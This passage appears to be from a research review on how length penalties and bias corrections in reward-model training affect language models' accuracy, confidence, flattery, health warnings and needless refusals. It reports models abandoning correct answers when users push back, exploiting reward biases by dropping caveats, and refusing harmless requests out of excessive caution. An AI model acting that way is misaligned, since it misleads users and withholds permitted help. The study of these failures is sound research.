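| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the model's confidence is no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

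The heavier penalty made answers 17% shorter and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 points compared with training without a penalty. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy. The lighter penalty ($\lambda = 4$) produced changes in the same direction, but they were close to the margin of error.

The model's overconfidence, measured as its average stated confidence minus its accuracy, grew from 24 points to 43. This was mainly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only four. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions per run, sampling error alone would give a much narrower interval, so the four runs must have differed widely.

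Lamparth and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged hedging. "Probably Lyon, though it may have been Paris" takes more tokens than "Lyon", and earlier studies found that reward models give hedged answers lower scores even when they are correct. This explanation fits the higher confidence better than the lower accuracy, because a model that stops hedging can still name the right city. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model gave confident answers higher scores in these runs.

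They also didn't measure whether the penalised models declined to answer more often. They consider this unlikely, partly because the grader compared answers with reference answers, but "I don't know" would be marked wrong too. The steady MMLU score suggests that the models hadn't lost knowledge in general, although picking a multiple-choice answer is easier than recalling a name.

The researchers also checked whether the length penalty increased flattery. When eight language models replied to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault, the replies that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty might favour agreement. But when a user questioned the trained models' correct answers, the models abandoned those answers about as often with the penalty (60% at $\lambda = 8$) as without it (58%).

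The experiment used one small policy, one reward model, one set of prompts and a very strong penalty. Some of the length rewards described earlier shortened maths answers without lowering accuracy, but a program could check whether those answers were right.

### Why tests on fixed answers miss the change

Developers often test a length correction on a benchmark of stored answers. This shows whether the corrected reward still rises with length, but not what answers a policy will write after training on that reward.

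Suppose a question has two likely answers, a hedged correct one and a blunt wrong one. The reward model gives the hedged answer 1.1, including an undeserved 0.3 for its length, and the blunt answer 1.0. Removing the length bonus lowers the hedged answer's score to 0.8, which is 0.2 below the blunt answer's, because the reward model also favors bluntness and the length bonus had offset that preference.

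The effect on a policy depends on how often its starting model wrote the blunt answer. The table gives the share of blunt answers at the optimum for two starting models, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Starting model | Before training | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely blunt | 1% | 0.4% | 7% |
| Often blunt | 40% | 20% | 83% |

A benchmark containing this pair would record one mistake by the corrected reward model, whichever policy the developer later trained. Among thousands of other pairs, that mistake would hardly change the total score.

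Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four starting models that all get the same benchmark scores when the reward, correction and benchmark are held fixed. The correction works without side effects on the first model. On the second, it improves the answers but strengthens a different bias. On the third, it strengthens a different bias without improving the answers, and on the fourth, it only makes the answers worse. Adding more stored answers to the benchmark or using perfect quality labels wouldn't distinguish these cases. The proof uses idealised mathematical models, so it shows that the benchmark can miss such failures, but not how common they are.

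Many benchmarks also record only which of two answers scores higher. If a correction halves every reward, the rankings stay the same, but training behaves as if the developer had doubled $\beta$.

The researchers found a similar problem with a published method. They applied Huang and colleagues' calibration, without tuning it for each model, to five reward models and used each one to pick the best of 64 answers. Across all the pooled AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But picking the best answer means comparing answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, this correlation was stronger than the one before the correction. The length-controlled win rate rose for two of the five reward models and fell for two. On GSM8K's maths problems, one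 reward model's choices became 3.6 points less accurate.

### What 30 papers on bias correction measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works. Five had evidence of worse answers in at least one setting, though for two of these (Huang and colleagues, and Fein and colleagues) the evidence came from the new tests. Another 12 reported better answers but didn't check enough other biases to rule out a shift. The remaining 13 either didn't measure how the correction affected the policy's answer quality or didn't separate its effect from other changes.

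One of the five is Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO. On the TL;DR summaries with $\beta = 0.05$, it lowered the GPT-4 win rate from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues called the change statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. With 256 comparisons per run, the difference is about two and a half standard errors. However, it is the largest of several differences, and GPT-4 may have preferred longer summaries, so it is weak evidence that the penalty made the summaries worse.

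Singhal and colleagues tried to balance the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. On WebGPT, this lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had learned little that predicted the raters' choices once length no longer did.

None of the 30 works measured the confidence of the trained policy's answers, so any of them could have missed a shift like the one in the GRPO experiment. The survey doesn't show that such a shift occurred.

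### Long answers as a sign of uncertainty

Long answers can also be a sign that a model is unsure. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, describe "verbosity compensation", in which a model adds unnecessary words even though the prompt asks for a concise answer. They compare it to how people hesitate when uncertain. For example, a model asked for the size of a dataset replied "It is very large" instead of 3,029. Another, asked what costumes some teenagers wore in a story, listed "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the answer was bunny costumes.

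The researchers tested 14 models on questions whose correct answers had no more than three tokens. The prompt asked for a single phrase if possible, and any answer longer than three tokens counted as verbose. Llama 3 70B gave verbose answers 14% of the time and GPT-4o 29%. The 50% that the paper's abstract reports for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's result on only one of the five datasets.

The next table compares the recall of concise and verbose answers, averaged over the 14 models. Recall is the percentage of the correct answer's tokens that appeared in the model's answer.

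| Questions | Concise answers | Verbose answers |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers (Qasper) | 62.8 | 42.4 |
| Several documents (LongBench) | 50.5 | 41.9 |
| Books and film scripts (NarrativeQA) | 39.0 | 29.7 |
| One relevant document among 30 (NQ30) | 54.6 | 45.3 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU, with the options as hints) | 65.8 | 53.1 |

Verbose answers had lower recall in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset, even though more words gave them more chances to include the right ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash on NarrativeQA was among the exceptions, with recall nine points higher when it was verbose. In the four models examined more closely, uncertainty rose with the length of the answer. The researchers suggest that an uncertain model spreads its probability over many possible first words, picks a safe one, such as a word from the question, and then has to keep writing to finish the sentence.

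Long answers can be less accurate on average even if a length penalty also lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's answers to different questions, and difficult questions can cause both rambling and mistakes. Suppose a model answers easy questions briefly and gets 90% of them right, but rambles on hard ones and gets 40% right. Shortening the rambling answers would not necessarily make more of them correct. Lamparth and colleagues instead trained the same model with and without a penalty and asked both versions the same questions, so they measured the penalty's effect.

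The answer lengths also differ. Zhang and colleagues counted a four-token answer as verbose, while the GRPO policy's ordinary answers averaged about 200 tokens.

Verbosity can be a useful sign that a model is unsure. Zhang and colleagues built a system that passes a question to a stronger model whenever the weaker one's answer is verbose. With Mistral 7B as the weaker model and GPT-4o as the stronger one, 16% of the final answers were verbose, compared with 29% for GPT-4o alone. A weaker model trained to be brief might be just as unsure but no longer ramble, and the system would then stop passing on the questions that model was unsure about.

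### Asking for brevity in the prompt

A developer can also ask for short answers in the system prompt, without training the model. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects 17 models' resistance to misinformation. Many of the questions, which were in English, French and Spanish, were based on satire and misleading posts. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won an election. The researchers used several neutral system prompts and several that asked for a brief answer.

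With the brief prompts, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse, and performance fell by up to 20%. The researchers suggest that short answers leave too little room for the explanation needed to reject a false claim. A model can accept the premise about France with one word, "Italy", but needs a sentence to reject it. However, a short sentence such as "No country has announced such a plan" would satisfy most requests for brevity, so the instruction doesn't force a model to make the mistake.

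Three LLM judges decided by majority vote whether each answer was acceptable, and they may have favored rebuttals that included an explanation. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

When the question has no false premise, asking for a shorter answer can reduce errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write about 183 people and 140 other subjects in 100 to 500 words. They split each answer into individual facts, checked these against Wikipedia, and used Google Search to check any that Wikipedia didn't support. In the biographies, the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

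To find out why, the researchers first tested whether early mistakes lead to later ones. They made the first sentence of each biography false, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. The rest of the text was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. The amount of earlier text made no difference either. But accuracy fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses up its most reliable facts and then turns to ones it knows less well.

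Their measure doesn't count omissions. Suppose a 100-word biography contains 20 facts and a 500-word one contains 100. At the measured rates, the short one would have about 19 true facts and one false one, and the long one about 90 true facts and nine or ten false ones. The short one is safer for a reader who will repeat everything in it, but the long one has far more correct information. The automatic check agreed with human annotators on 89% of facts, so a difference of four points is only reliable if the check's errors are about equally common at every length.

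Brevity helped with the biographies because GPT-4o left out its more doubtful details. On the misinformation questions, short answers sometimes left out the correction.

### Warnings in simplified health answers

Omissions can be particularly harmful in health answers, where a reader may act on a fact without knowing its exception. When Qiu and colleagues trained models to answer health questions at a grade 6 reading level, some answers became simpler by losing information. One answer about cholesterol drugs still named statins but merged bile-acid sequestrants, fibrates, niacin and PCSK9 inhibitors into one vague group.

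The losses were larger on questions that asked for advice than on those that asked for a definition. Compared with prompting alone, token-level GRPO training left Llama 3.1 8B with 13 fewer correct results on the 159 advice questions, but only one fewer on the 67 definition questions. Accuracy may fall less on definitions because they usually have one main point, while good advice often consists of several steps or options. With so few questions, though, the difference could be partly due to chance.

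Because the reward penalised medical terms and ignored completeness, writing "other medicines" could earn more than naming the drug classes.

Omitting a drug class loses a fact, which is different from losing a warning. Qiu and colleagues write that models often omit qualifiers when simplifying, but didn't count how often. Their accuracy test would detect a missing warning only if the multiple-choice question covered it.

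Readability formulas can't detect the loss either. The sentence "You can take ibuprofen for the pain unless you have kidney disease or take blood thinners" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 7.6. Deleting everything from "unless" onwards lowers the grade to 4.0. Putting the warning in a second sentence, "Don't take it if you have kidney disease or take blood thinners", lowers it to 3.6. The text can therefore be just as simple with the warning as without it, but training a policy only on the grade doesn't reward it for keeping the warning.

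Zhou and colleagues' content check could also miss a lost warning. A revision might keep "ibuprofen", "kidney disease" and "blood thinners" but drop "unless", and so recommend the drug to people who should avoid it. A developer of a health chatbot could instead list the warnings in the original answer and check that the revision preserves the meaning of each one.

### Toxic wording, harmful help and needless refusal

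Length can affect safety in different ways, depending on what a test counts as unsafe. The evidence on toxic wording, harmful help and needless refusal is indirect, because none of the studies discussed here trained the same model with and without a length penalty and measured the three separately.

A longer answer has more chances to include toxic wording, such as insults, threats or slurs. If each sentence had a one in 1,000 chance of being toxic, a five-sentence answer would contain toxic wording 0.5% of the time and a 50-sentence answer about 5% of the time. This may partly explain why UPO's answers were less toxic than those of the DPO and KTO models, which gave rambling answers. Researchers could test this by comparing answers of equal length or by measuring the share of sentences that are toxic.

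Harmful help means advice or instructions that make harm more likely, and it can be polite. Shortening an answer could make it safer or more dangerous. Instructions for making a weapon are less useful to an attacker if half the steps are missing. But in one example from *Phare*, a user is proud of eating under 1,000 calories a day. A reply that congratulates her and then explains the risks becomes harmful if the model leaves out the risks.

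Le Jeune and colleagues count an answer to such a message as safe if it mentions the risks, suggests professional help or a safer alternative, expresses concern or refuses to advise. They count it as unsafe if it gives guidance without the necessary caveats. A length penalty could lower a model's safety score by removing caveats, even if the model gave no new harmful advice. The researchers report the effect of brevity instructions only for the questions about facts and misinformation, so their results don't show whether this happens. DPO's long answers had the best safety score in Janiak and colleagues' main experiment, but the training methods differed in much more than length, so that comparison doesn't show whether shortening answers makes them less safe either.

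Of all the measures, a length penalty seems most likely to worsen needless refusal, because refusals are among the shortest replies. With $\lambda = 4$, a 20-token refusal loses 0.8 points and a 200-token answer loses 8. The policy would get a higher reward for refusing a harmless request unless the reward model scored the helpful answer at least 7.2 points higher.

Some evidence of this problem comes from Miao and colleagues (2025), who, as Lamparth and colleagues report, applied a fixed length penalty during PPO training of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The win rate still fell late in training, and by then the models had started to refuse requests out of excessive caution. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them.

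Of the 30 surveyed works, Lamparth and colleagues list a measurement of refusals for only one, CROME, which trains reward models to ignore irrelevant features in general. When CROME's reward model chose among several answers, it picked refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the uncorrected reward model did. This small increase can't be attributed to shorter answers, because CROME doesn't target length alone.
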